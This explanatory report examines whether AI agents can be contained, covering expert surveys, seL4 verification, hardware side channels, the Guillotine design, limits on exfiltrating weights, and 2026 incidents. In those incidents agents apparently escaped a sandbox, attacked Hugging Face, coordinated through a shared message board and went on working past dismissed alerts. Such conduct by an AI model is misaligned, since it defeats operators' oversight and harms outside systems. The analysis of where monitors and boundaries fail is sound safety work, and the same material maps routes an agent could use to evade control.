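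*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts from many countries judged 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own area, they estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by late 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for "dangerous capabilities" was 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and 12% if they adopted pragmatic safeguards. For AI misalignment, the corresponding averages were about 17% and 9%.

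The "dangerous capabilities" category includes self-proliferation, in which an AI system spreads copies of itself, and this is close to the case of copied weights. But the category also includes deception, weapons development, persuasion and political strategy, and the 21.5% can't be broken down by capability.

The oldest of the five surveys is now mainly of historical interest. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Some of them estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. This is the most extreme form of lasting loss of control. The median answers to this and two similar questions were 5% or 10%.

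| Survey | Who answered | Question closest to containment | Which of the six events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, cybersecurity section | About 40 US national security practitioners, April–July 2026 | Could operators regain control of an AI system that exceeded its scope? | Lasting loss of control, given an earlier failure |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, main survey | 111 practitioners, including those above | How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Lasting loss of control, or possibly none |
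| Field | 111 AI experts, published 2025 | Can people always turn off AIs that behave badly? | Lasting loss of control, without a probability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, superforecasters and the public, May–June 2026 | How likely is an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050? | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | How likely are dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe by 2030? | None separately; copied weights is part of the category |
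| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | How likely is inability to control AI to cause extinction or similar? | Lasting loss of control, at its most extreme |

None of these questions is about a misconfigured boundary, a broken boundary or a rogue deployment, although engineers argue most about the first two.

### Why polls of concern don't measure the chance of escape

Industry polls survey the people who run agents much more directly. The security company Heimdal (2026) polled 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US. In the US, 29% of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level practitioners who manage it. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%. The gap fits the idea that people who work with a system every day see more of its faults. But "AI risk" could mean an agent that breaks out of its sandbox or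 an employee who pastes customer records into a chatbot.

Other polls cover different topics. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* describes one, sponsored by the software company OpenText, in which 1,878 IT and security practitioners answered questions about how their companies use AI and handle its risks. WICPA's *Survey* (2026) reports that 63% of practitioners in a SANS Institute poll had found significant shortcomings in AI for detecting and responding to threats. That result measures how well defenders' tools work, which is a separate question from containment, because an agent that is useless at detecting threats could still be perfectly contained.

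Even a survey that asked explicitly about AI escape would not show how likely experts think escape is if it asked only how concerned they are. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that people may find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their results could not separate these reasons. A hotel owner may well be more concerned about a 1% chance that an AI agent leaks every guest's payment details than about a 50% chance that it sends a supplier a silly email.

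The share of people concerned about a risk is not the probability of that risk either. If 1,000 engineers all put the chance of an escape at 2% and all found that alarming, a poll would show 100% concern. In Field's results, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Those views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

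Many of these polls also come from companies with something to sell. IT Brief Australia quoted Steve Martano, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, who said that most data on AI risk reflects "the supply side of the equation". (Martano was commenting on a different survey, of security executives.)

### Who answers and how the question is put

Selection also affects the academic surveys. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people, whom they found through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The researchers warn that their sample may contain too many people who already regard AI as an important policy issue.

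A low response rate can make this kind of error large. In Field's survey, 35% of participants agreed that people can always turn AIs off. If 60% of those who never replied would have agreed, the figure for everyone Field contacted would be nearly 58%. A bigger sample doesn't fix this problem. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most did not differ. This is reassuring about the traits they could observe, but two researchers with the same job and publications may still differ in how much they worry, and therefore in whether they respond.

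The samples may also overlap. Many of the experts in the Delphi study became co-authors of the paper, and Tkeshelashvili is on the author list. Two surveys may agree partly because they reached the same circle of people.

Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues asked half of their participants for the year by which machines would have a given probability of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the probability for a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second group's in 34. Of respondents asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, 51% gave a probability above 10%. Of those asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general, 47% did. The first event is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions and the gap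 is small enough to be chance, but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Definitions of "catastrophe" differ even more. It means over a million deaths in the Delphi study, over 10 million in the national security survey, and over a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The institute's median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. The different definitions may explain much of the gap between that estimate and the Delphi panel's 21.5%.

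### Disagreement among experts and uncertainty within each

A panel's average answer doesn't show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. If the average is 33%, every expert could have said 33%, which would mean they are all unsure but agree with each other. The average would also be 33% if a third of them were certain the event will happen and the rest were certain it won't.

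A simple identity separates the two. If expert *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and the average is *p̄*, then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of *pᵢ*

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as a variance, of someone who trusts all the experts equally. The first term on the right is the experts' average individual uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement among them. For example, two people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the national security survey answered 15% and 75%. Their average is 45%, and the identity gives 0.2475 = 0.1575 + 0.09. Disagreement accounts for a little over a third of the total, even though the two answers look far apart.

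Disagreement and shared uncertainty need different remedies. Experts can reduce disagreement by comparing definitions and evidence, as the participants in a 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried to do. If they all estimate 33%, more discussion won't help much, and they need new evidence about the world. The Delphi method mainly addresses disagreement, so its participants' estimates may converge without any of them knowing more.

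Published error ranges often don't show how much experts disagree. Saeri and colleagues report a panel average of 21.5%, with a range of 16.9% to 26.4%. That range reflects how precisely they measured the average, and individual experts could have answered anywhere from 0% to 100%. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

### What is missing for engineers

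None of these surveys asks systems, hardware and security engineers separately how likely an agent is to escape from a specified environment, so no polling supports claims about what "hardware engineers think" or "security people think". The engineers quoted in news reports are the ones journalists chose to call and who chose to answer, so their quotes show that an argument exists, but not how many of their colleagues agree with it.

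The cybersecurity answers in the national security survey tentatively suggest that much of the doubt about recovery concerns how operators build and run their systems, rather than a fixed view of what agents can do. If that also holds for escape, a survey that didn't specify the conditions would probably measure mostly what each profession assumes about them.

Field's figures also give some reason to doubt that profession is the main dividing line. On whether people can always turn AIs off, academics averaged 2.93 out of 5, people in industry 2.71, and safety researchers 1.29, so working on safety went with a much larger difference than working in industry. But the industry group had at most 18 people, all engineers and researchers in AI and related fields. The figures therefore can't show whether people who design hypervisors would answer differently from people who investigate break-ins.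 For now, readers have to judge the two groups' arguments on their merits, without knowing how many people hold them.

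## Systems and hardware engineers on whether a boundary can hold

Engineers who believe in containment don't usually expect the model to behave well. James Mickens told the Harvard Gazette that the July incidents showed that even leading AI companies "cannot guarantee model alignment in all scenarios", and argued for new software and hardware to enforce limits on models that misbehave. The case that such a boundary can hold has four premises:

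1. Engineers can make the boundary small.
2. They can check a small boundary thoroughly, or even prove it correct.
3. The hardware behaves as the proof assumes.
4. An agent inside the boundary can still do useful work.

If all four premises are true, an operator could run an agent behind a boundary that even a highly capable agent can't break. The argument is mainly about broken boundaries, on the assumption that operators configure and maintain them properly. Two engineers who both say "containment won't work" may be rejecting different premises.

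### How small a boundary can be

Any code that an agent's commands can reach may contain a mistake that the agent can exploit. In *seL4* (2026), Gernot Heiser, a professor of operating systems at UNSW Sydney, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so one with 20 million would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Heiser favours the microkernel, a kernel stripped to the minimum. File systems, network software and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel mostly keeps them apart. The microkernel seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines, so by the same rule it would have 10 to 36 bugs.

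The comparison is a little unfair to mainstream systems, because much of their code is drivers for devices that a given computer doesn't have, and attackers can't use most bugs. But the difference is more than a thousandfold, so it would still be large after correcting for both.

The verdict on off-the-shelf virtual machines that Schneier endorsed in September 2026 is about boundaries that are too large. The security firm Trail of Bits had tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it attributed the agent's success to the machines' attack surface, which even a display increases. This is a strong objection to the virtual machines that people commonly use, but it supports the premise that size matters. A commenter on Schneier's post quoted another passage, apparently from the same findings, about Firecracker, virtual-machine software written to have a minimal attack surface. The agent froze the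 Firecracker machine but did not escape. The tester thought it might have escaped with more time, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that the boundary would hold.

A microkernel can also limit the damage from a flaw in a simulated device. A virtual machine needs a program that imitates its disk, network card and display. On many systems that program has wide access to the real computer, so an agent that takes it over has nearly escaped. On seL4 each virtual machine has a separate one, which runs without special privileges. Heiser argues that it therefore can't break the isolation between virtual machines, even if it is full of bugs.

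The main advantage of a small kernel is that people can check all of it, but even a few thousand lines can contain a fatal mistake. Heiser notes that several commercial microkernels have had critical vulnerabilities, and titled a 2014 blog post "Security Fiasco: Why small is necessary but not sufficient for security".

### What the seL4 proof covers

Testing can reveal bugs but can't show that none are left. Formal verification can show this, within limits, by treating a program as a mathematical object and proving statements about everything it could do. A computer checks each step of the proof.

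The central theorem about seL4 is called functional correctness. As the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains, it states that the kernel's code, written in the language C, behaves exactly as its specification describes and does nothing more. For some configurations, another proof shows that the machine code does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it. A third set of proofs concerns security, and shows that the specification enforces three properties:

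- Integrity: a program can't change data without permission.
- Availability: it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- Confidentiality: it can't learn other programs' information without permission.

Suppose the hotel puts its agent in one virtual machine and the guests' payment records in another, with no way for the two to communicate. If the proof's assumptions hold, nothing the agent does can change the records. The theorem covers every possible sequence of commands, so it applies however capable the agent is. This is probably the best reason to think that containment could survive further progress in AI, since a test result applies only to the agents tested. To change the records, a more capable agent would have to look for a way around the assumptions.

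The seL4 Foundation reports no functional correctness defects in the kernel's verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code. The foundation exists to promote seL4, and far more attackers have studied Linux, but neither fact easily explains why the defects in seL4 turned up only in the parts without a proof.

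Proofs are expensive, though. The original one took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, then verifying *n* lines takes about

11 × (*n* / 8,500)² person-years.

A kernel a thousand times larger, with 8.5 million lines, would take 11 million person-years to verify. Dividing it into a thousand independent parts the size of seL4 would reduce that to 1,000 × 11 = 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls that kind of calculation highly optimistic because the parts also need specifications for how they interact. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to formal methods. Even if AI made proofs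 take a thousandth of the work, the undivided kernel would still take 11,000 person-years, so engineers who want a proof have a strong reason to start with something small.

Most objections to this premise are about how much of a working system the proof covers, not whether the proof is correct. When Heiser wrote in March 2026, the verification covered only a single processor core, while a typical server has dozens. A version that would run separate kernels on many cores was still in progress. seL4's support for Intel's virtualisation features is also unverified, and developers have found defects in it. At the 2026 summit, Ryan Barry of the verification company Proofcraft described extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors, including the virtual processors that guest operating systems use. A proof therefore exists for some machines that could hold an agent, but probably not for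 the one the hotel rents.

The specification is another possible weak point, because code can perfectly match a specification that doesn't mean what people think it does. According to Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, what developers would expect from reading seL4's manual "is not quite yet what's been proved". Software that runs on the kernel also needs its own proofs. *Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*, from Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that works on seL4, acknowledges that building on the kernel doesn't by itself make an operating system secure. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, told the 2026 summit that every component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

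None of these people is hostile to seL4. June Andronick of Proofcraft, one of its leading advocates, warned against overselling it as early as 2022. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, she told colleagues that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

The usual reply is to extend the proofs upward from the kernel. Some seL4 configurations already include a verified initialiser, which reads a written plan of which components may access what and provably sets up the system to match. This would prevent one kind of misconfiguration, where the settings differ from the plan. But if the hotel owner's plan mistakenly allows access to the whole internet, the initialiser will set up that access.

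### What the proof leaves to the chip

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists all the assumptions behind seL4's proofs. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that run only at start-up are correct, and people can review those lines by hand. They also assume that the hardware works correctly, which is much harder for a software engineer to check, and hardware engineers mostly add reasons to doubt it.

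Rowhammer is one reason. Computer memory stores bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows of cells. In 2014, researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly accessing the same rows could disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. A program could therefore change data it had no permission to change, without making a forbidden request to the kernel, even if the kernel's code was correct. The proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel wrote to it, which those chips sometimes fail to do. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

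Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploit a technique that modern processors use to save time. The processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Those traces change how long later operations take. By measuring these times, one program could work out data belonging to another program or to the kernel.

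With Rowhammer, the memory failed to do what its makers promised. With Spectre, the processor could give every program the correct results and still leak secrets through timing. Its official description specifies results but not how long they take, so a proof based on that description doesn't cover such leaks. The foundation's confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel of information, but the foundation says, "We know this not to be the case." Its other proofs don't need that assumption.

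A timing leak only lets an agent read data, so the danger depends on what the data is. An agent that reads an administrator's password may be able to use it to get out, even if the boundary has no other flaw. If the chip holds nothing secret, the leak is of almost no use to the agent.

As a repair, Ge, Heiser and two colleagues proposed in *Time Protection* (2018) that operating systems should prevent leaks through timing just as they already prevent programs from reading one another's memory. Sison explains that for every part of the processor whose state can affect timing, the operating system must either give each program its own share or clear that part before the next program runs. After clearing it, the system waits until a fixed time so that the duration of the clearing doesn't leak information. Ge tried this on Intel-type and Arm processors, but those processors lacked some of the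 necessary operations, and some channels were impossible to close. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on an experimental processor that has the missing features, so the flaw looks fixable, but only in new chips.

A simpler answer is to stop sharing the chip. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a machine designed this way, in one of the most detailed proposals for containing the model itself as well as the commands it sends. The model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. This removes many timing leaks, because the two share almost no hardware. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model, inspect its memory or cut its power, and they examine every request the model makes to a network, disk or other device.

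The design also assumes that the electronic boundary may fail. Five of the machine's seven administrators must agree to loosen its restrictions, but three are enough to tighten them. If the control console and the hypervisor stop exchanging regular signals, the machine powers down and disconnects. The more drastic settings damage the cables so that someone has to replace them, or destroy the whole installation, for example by fire or flooding.

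Mickens and colleagues propose an architecture but do not report building or testing it. They concede that it would cost model owners more, and want regulation to require it for the riskiest models. Its most doubtful component is a "misbehaviour detector" that decides when the model has done something suspicious. The design treats this detector as a black box but still relies on it. Separate cores can guarantee that every request passes through the hypervisor, but something still has to judge whether a request is harmless.

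### Whether a contained agent is still useful

Geiger (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, points out that coding agents need to run commands, read and write files and use the network, which is "the same capability profile as a compromised workload". In other words, a working agent needs much the same access an intruder would want. Geiger concludes that no single sandbox technology covers the whole threat.

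Supporters of small boundaries can answer part of this by pointing out that the boundary can be small even if the space inside it is large. An agent can have all of Linux or Windows, and any tools, inside its virtual machine while a tiny kernel outside confines it. This is becoming practical on seL4, which on its own lacks even a file system. The programme for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit included a live demonstration by Bill Nguyen of UNSW Sydney, in which a system based on seL4 would run a Windows desktop. Guangtao Zhu, also of UNSW, presented a prototype for running many short-lived applications on servers, a use of seL4 that Zhu said "remains underexplored".

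Strong isolation also has practical drawbacks. Wang and Zheng (2026) object in *Sandlock* that containers and small virtual machines take time to start, need extra privileges and leave developers with system images to manage. Their alternative confines an ordinary Linux process. This is lighter, but it relies on the large kernel that the process shares with everything else. An operator who starts a new sandbox for each of 10,000 short tasks may well prefer it.

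Janet Kuo told Superuser, an online publication about open-source infrastructure, that agents which only summarise text may be fine in standard containers, but those that run generated code or use the network need strict sandboxing. For agents that need sandboxing, Kuo recommended Kata Containers, which give each container its own kernel.

The harder problem is the access an agent has *through* its boundary. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, describes an agent whose limits covered which booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A sandbox can control whether an agent reaches a service, but limiting what the agent does there requires a separate rule and something to enforce it. This is the problem of out-of-scope actions, which proofs about the kernel can't solve.

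In a 30 September post assessing the dispute, Green found evidence for both sides. OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws, which suggests that ordinary boundaries are too weak for them. But OpenAI had also left a publicly known flaw unpatched for weeks, so its experience isn't a fair test of what a careful operator could do. Green added that the problem had continued after the summer. In September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot.

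A design that considers one sandbox at a time can miss ways that agents influence one another. A passage Willison quoted from the post describes agents in separately isolated sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green warned that email, chat and shared documents could connect personal agents in the same way. Every sandbox in such a system could pass every check its designer thought of. To contain the group, the designer has to treat each shared service as part of the boundary, which makes the boundary much larger than the kernel.

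This makes the premise about useful work the weakest of the four, at least for agents like the hotel's. It is much stronger for some other jobs, so whether a contained agent can be useful depends on its task. A model that searches for mathematical proofs can work for weeks on a disconnected machine with a proof checker and a library, and it only needs to output a file that another computer can check. An agent that answers a company's email can't do its job without reaching people outside.

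### How long it takes to copy a model

Some limits on escape don't depend on anyone's code. A network link can carry only so much data per second, and a model's weights are large. Suppose they take up two terabytes, which is 2 × 10¹² bytes or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Over a link capped at 10 megabits a second, copying them takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

At one gigabit a second, it takes about 4.4 hours. The same calculation for smaller things shows how narrow this protection is. The last column is for a very slow leak, such as a faint timing signal.

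| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | about 5,000 years |
| A private code repository | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds | 93 days |
| A password | 20 bytes | less than a microsecond | 16 microseconds | 1.6 seconds |

Of the six events, the cap directly addresses only copied weights. It does almost nothing about an out-of-scope action, a misconfigured boundary or a broken one, because an agent can attack a stranger's computer, as OpenAI's agents did, with very little bandwidth and without moving its weights. The cap also doesn't prevent a rogue deployment, because the weights are already inside the company and its internal links are far faster. It could make a lasting loss of control less likely, but only indirectly, by keeping the sole copies on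 machines that the company can switch off.

Even for copied weights, the cap only slows the transfer, so someone has to stop it before it finishes. OpenAI lacked control of its agents for about twelve days in July. If the agents had spent all that time sending out two terabytes of weights at 10 megabits a second, they would have sent about 65% of them. At one gigabit a second, they could have sent nearly 65 complete copies. Nobody could run the full model from 65% of its weights, so in this example the slower link would have kept a working copy from getting out. It would not have done so if nobody had noticed the transfer for seven months, which is how long Anthropic took to find its January incident.

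The calculation also assumes that the cap covers all outgoing traffic combined and that the agent can't change it. If software sets the cap, that software is part of the boundary and may have flaws like any other part. A hardware engineer would rather use a link that physically can't exceed the cap. The thief might also accept a compressed copy of the model that works less well, and a copy a quarter of the size would take a quarter of the time to send. An employee could also carry the weights out on a disk without using the network.

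However, a cap on outgoing data restricts the agent's work surprisingly little. If a page of text takes 3,000 bytes, a cap of 10 megabits a second still lets the agent send over 400 pages a second, and it can download its tools at full speed. A stolen copy also needs hardware to run on. Two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of ten specialised chips with 200 gigabytes each, and the hotel's server has none. A thief can rent such chips, but renting them takes money and leaves records. These are among the few arguments for containment that don't get weaker if the agent turns out to be cleverer than expected.

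### The claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued for the opposite conclusion without relying on engineering. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), they argued that strict containment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. They reasoned that strict containment would require people to simulate what the superintelligence will do, and that no procedure can always succeed at that.

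The argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no single procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem). A perfect checker would correctly determine, for any program, whether it would ever do harm. For any program *P*, one could write a program *Q* that first runs a harmless simulation of *P* and then, if *P* stops, does something harmful. *Q* does harm exactly when *P* stops, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

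This proof is correct, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular machine can hold a particular agent. It rules out a method that works for *every* program, but people may still be able to establish the facts about a particular one. The same mathematics rules out a general procedure for deciding whether programs match their specifications, yet people proved that seL4 matches its own. The proof also doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence. It applies equally to word processors, and nobody concludes from it that they can't be contained.

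More importantly, engineers can build a boundary without predicting what the program inside it will do. A computer without a network connection can't send email, whatever software it runs. The hotel's sandbox blocks access to the payment folder whether or not the agent would misuse it. This kind of containment forbids a whole class of actions, including harmless ones.

Turing's result applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could follow a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. This is impractical because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that nobody can predict a complex program's behaviour by simulating every possibility.

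Their result matters most for a boundary that lets an agent do nearly anything and relies on a monitor to block only what is harmful. Guillotine's misbehaviour detector has roughly that job. If the agent can run any program, any detector will sometimes stop a harmless program, miss a harmful one or never reach a decision. An operator can reduce the misses by blocking everything the detector can't show to be safe, but the agent can then do less of its work.

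## Security engineers on whether organisations will keep the boundary closed

James Mickens co-designed Guillotine, so he presumably thinks engineers can build a strong boundary. But when the Harvard Gazette asked him which measures might work best against escapes, he said a key challenge was making sure AI companies are "actually using these mechanisms".

Many security engineers start by asking whether a company with a deadline will build and configure the boundary as designed, maintain it, and stop work when the alarm goes off. A systems engineer can ask instead whether the boundary would hold if people did build and configure it as designed. Security engineers can't answer their question with proofs about a kernel, because the answer depends on managers, budgets and whoever is on call at the weekend.

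People who ask this question disagree about what the incidents of 2026 show. Some think the incidents exposed bad engineering, which companies can correct. Others think organisations will keep making mistakes, and that more capable agents will find more of them.

### The case that it was bad engineering

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai interviewed several security professionals for the news site TechCrunch. Сизов (2026) published the interviews in Ukrainian as *Помилка OpenAI призвела до злому Hugging Face на базі штучного інтелекту*. Jake Williams, a security veteran, called the incident a massive failure of control. He remarked that one person will say the model broke out of the sandbox, while another will say OpenAI didn't build the sandbox properly, so of course the model got out. Dan Guido, founder of Trail of Bits, called it a containment failure with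 the safeguards switched off.

They argue that OpenAI's sandbox fell short of standards the profession already had, that a sandbox meeting those standards would have prevented the attack or ended it quickly, and that companies can meet them from now on. If all three claims are true, the attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about whether a competent operator can contain an agent.

Good evidence supports the claim about standards. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, pointed out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI had isolated its agents but let all of them reach one shared component with network access, which Horatau considered a classic design error. Web browser makers assume that their sandboxes will eventually fail, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Alderson, an engineer who had written about sandboxes for agents in January, thought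 that every security professional they knew would have rejected OpenAI's design in review.

However, Williams and Guido spoke in July, when little more than two short company posts had been published. OpenAI's fuller report in August partly supported their claims, but OpenAI also said in it that the agents had needed a previously unknown flaw to escape. "Badly designed" therefore fits the sandbox better than "misconfigured", because the settings did roughly what OpenAI intended but the design relied too heavily on one component.

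The claim that better practice would have stopped the attack is plausible, though most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face's side. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reported that the agents took 17,600 actions there in four and a half days, nearly three a minute, and that most failed. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar called this "insanely noisy" and saw "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". The commentary *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* blamed both companies, OpenAI for failing to isolate its models and Hugging Face for leaving its production database open to them.

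Agents may not always be this noisy, though. The Next Web also quoted Nico Waisman, chief information security officer at XBOW, who said that the agent had no reason to be quiet because nobody had asked it to be. An agent with a reason to hide would be harder to catch, so a defence that depends on noise would look much weaker against it.

So far, the evidence on whether companies will now meet the standards is mostly their own promises. Alderson thought the obvious conclusion was to run cybersecurity tests only on computers with no internet access, but noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said it would do so.

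### The case that mistakes are permanent

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who examined OpenAI's agents, called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She explained in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that a company can harden its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable and, if they still have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes.

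For this argument to hold, organisations must also keep making mistakes, agents must get better at finding those mistakes faster than organisations get better at removing them, and agents must keep looking for them.

OpenAI's own incident report supports the first. It says that production systems change rapidly, and that gaps often appear through human error or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A sandbox could therefore pass a careful review in January and be open in March without anyone deciding to open it. An OpenAI employee who spoke anonymously to Booth said that the company always tries to fix the ways out that models find, but that nobody can fix everything "a creative AI can do".

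A small model shows why the race between finding and removing flaws matters so much. Suppose a boundary has *m* flaws, and over a year agents have a probability *q* of finding each one, independently. The formula for repeated jobs then gives the chance that they find at least one:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

With 20 flaws and *q* at 1%, the risk is about 18%. If the company removes 15 of the flaws, it falls to about 5%. If agents then become ten times better at searching, so that *q* is 10%, it rises to 41%, more than twice the original risk. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *m* or *q* for a real AI company. But the formula shows how a company could greatly improve its security and still have more escapes.

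The best reply from the "bad engineering" side is that the defender can search too. OpenAI recommends that organisations continually run their own AI agents against their own systems. If the company in the example uses such agents to find and fix nine out of ten of its remaining flaws first, each flaw has only a 1% chance of surviving and being found, and the total risk returns to about 5%. The company also gets to search before its agents do, and it can read its own code and settings. It can add independent barriers, so that an agent needs several flaws at once, or remove a connection altogether, which leaves no flaws to find on that route.

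The best reply from the other side is that all of this advice is old. Horatau wrote that the profession has been tripping over sandboxes for more than 30 years. If so, ignorance didn't cause the attack in July, and more knowledge won't prevent the next one. OpenAI could afford good security engineers, knew what its models were good at, and had just repaired the system through which they escaped again. Three more organisations disclosed incidents within about two weeks. (Anthropic and Meta used the same outside supplier, so this is weaker evidence of a general habit than four separate failures would be.)

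Cotra's argument is most open to challenge on motivation, because it depends on the model wanting to cheat on its test. A model that didn't want to cheat would have little reason to look for holes. She thinks AI companies, researchers and governments should work on this with shared minimum standards. Neither she nor Mickens expects companies to manage on their own. Cotra wants uniformly enforced rules, and Mickens thinks society would be irresponsible to leave the risks unexamined.

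### Alarms that people heard

People inside OpenAI saw warning signs several times before the company stopped the ExploitGym test on 20 July. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, 55 days before the stop. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, 23 days before the stop, and another alert came on 5 July, 15 days before. After a further alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to stop the test. AISI, by comparison, ended its runs within an hour of an alert.

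Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, put OpenAI's admission more strongly than the company did. OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The claim that an earlier response would have prevented the breach is an inference, but a fairly safe one for a response on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, because stopping the test and keeping it stopped would have removed most of the agents involved.

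One common explanation for why the test went on is that people stop believing an alarm that is usually wrong. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 runs contain a real escape attempt, and a monitor catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will raise about 109 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Reviewers at Anthropic seem to have lost trust in alarms this way. Alderson quotes the company's admission that human reviewers sometimes dismissed flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

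But it doesn't explain what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. The responders had correctly linked the activity to the test and to the agents' message board when they advised letting the test continue. Alderson argues that the most important control worked perfectly that day and that the run still continued.

Signs of an attack may have looked normal because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. What the responders learned also was not shared widely. When OpenAI made its repairs on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, which may have affected someone's decision, though that is only a guess.

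Scale could explain some of the rest. Willison could see how a company might miss a tiny subset of its agents leaving messages for one another. Booth's anonymous source said that OpenAI carefully monitored what agents did on its Codex platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that lacked this monitoring by default. Zack Korman, who runs a company that sells oversight of agents, called it "irresponsible" not to watch a cybersecurity test closely. Scale and missing monitoring can excuse a company for not noticing what its agents did, but not for carrying on after it noticed.

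Hugging Face had a similar problem. Its tools combined the agents' activity into a signal of an attack but did not alert a person in time. The Next Web quoted Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln, who called this "the exact gap between seeing and stopping".

OpenAI may have been warned even earlier. The Stack cited a Financial Times report that the company had received warnings that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. This account is second-hand. Large companies receive many warnings that come to nothing, so nobody can judge whether a reasonable manager would have acted on these without knowing who gave them or how specific they were.

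Outsiders have had little chance to examine these decisions. According to Alderson, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the account of who knew what, and when, is still mainly OpenAI's. The account shows that people let a test continue after an alert, but not how often staff at OpenAI or elsewhere stop tests promptly, because those cases rarely become news.

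### What a tighter boundary costs

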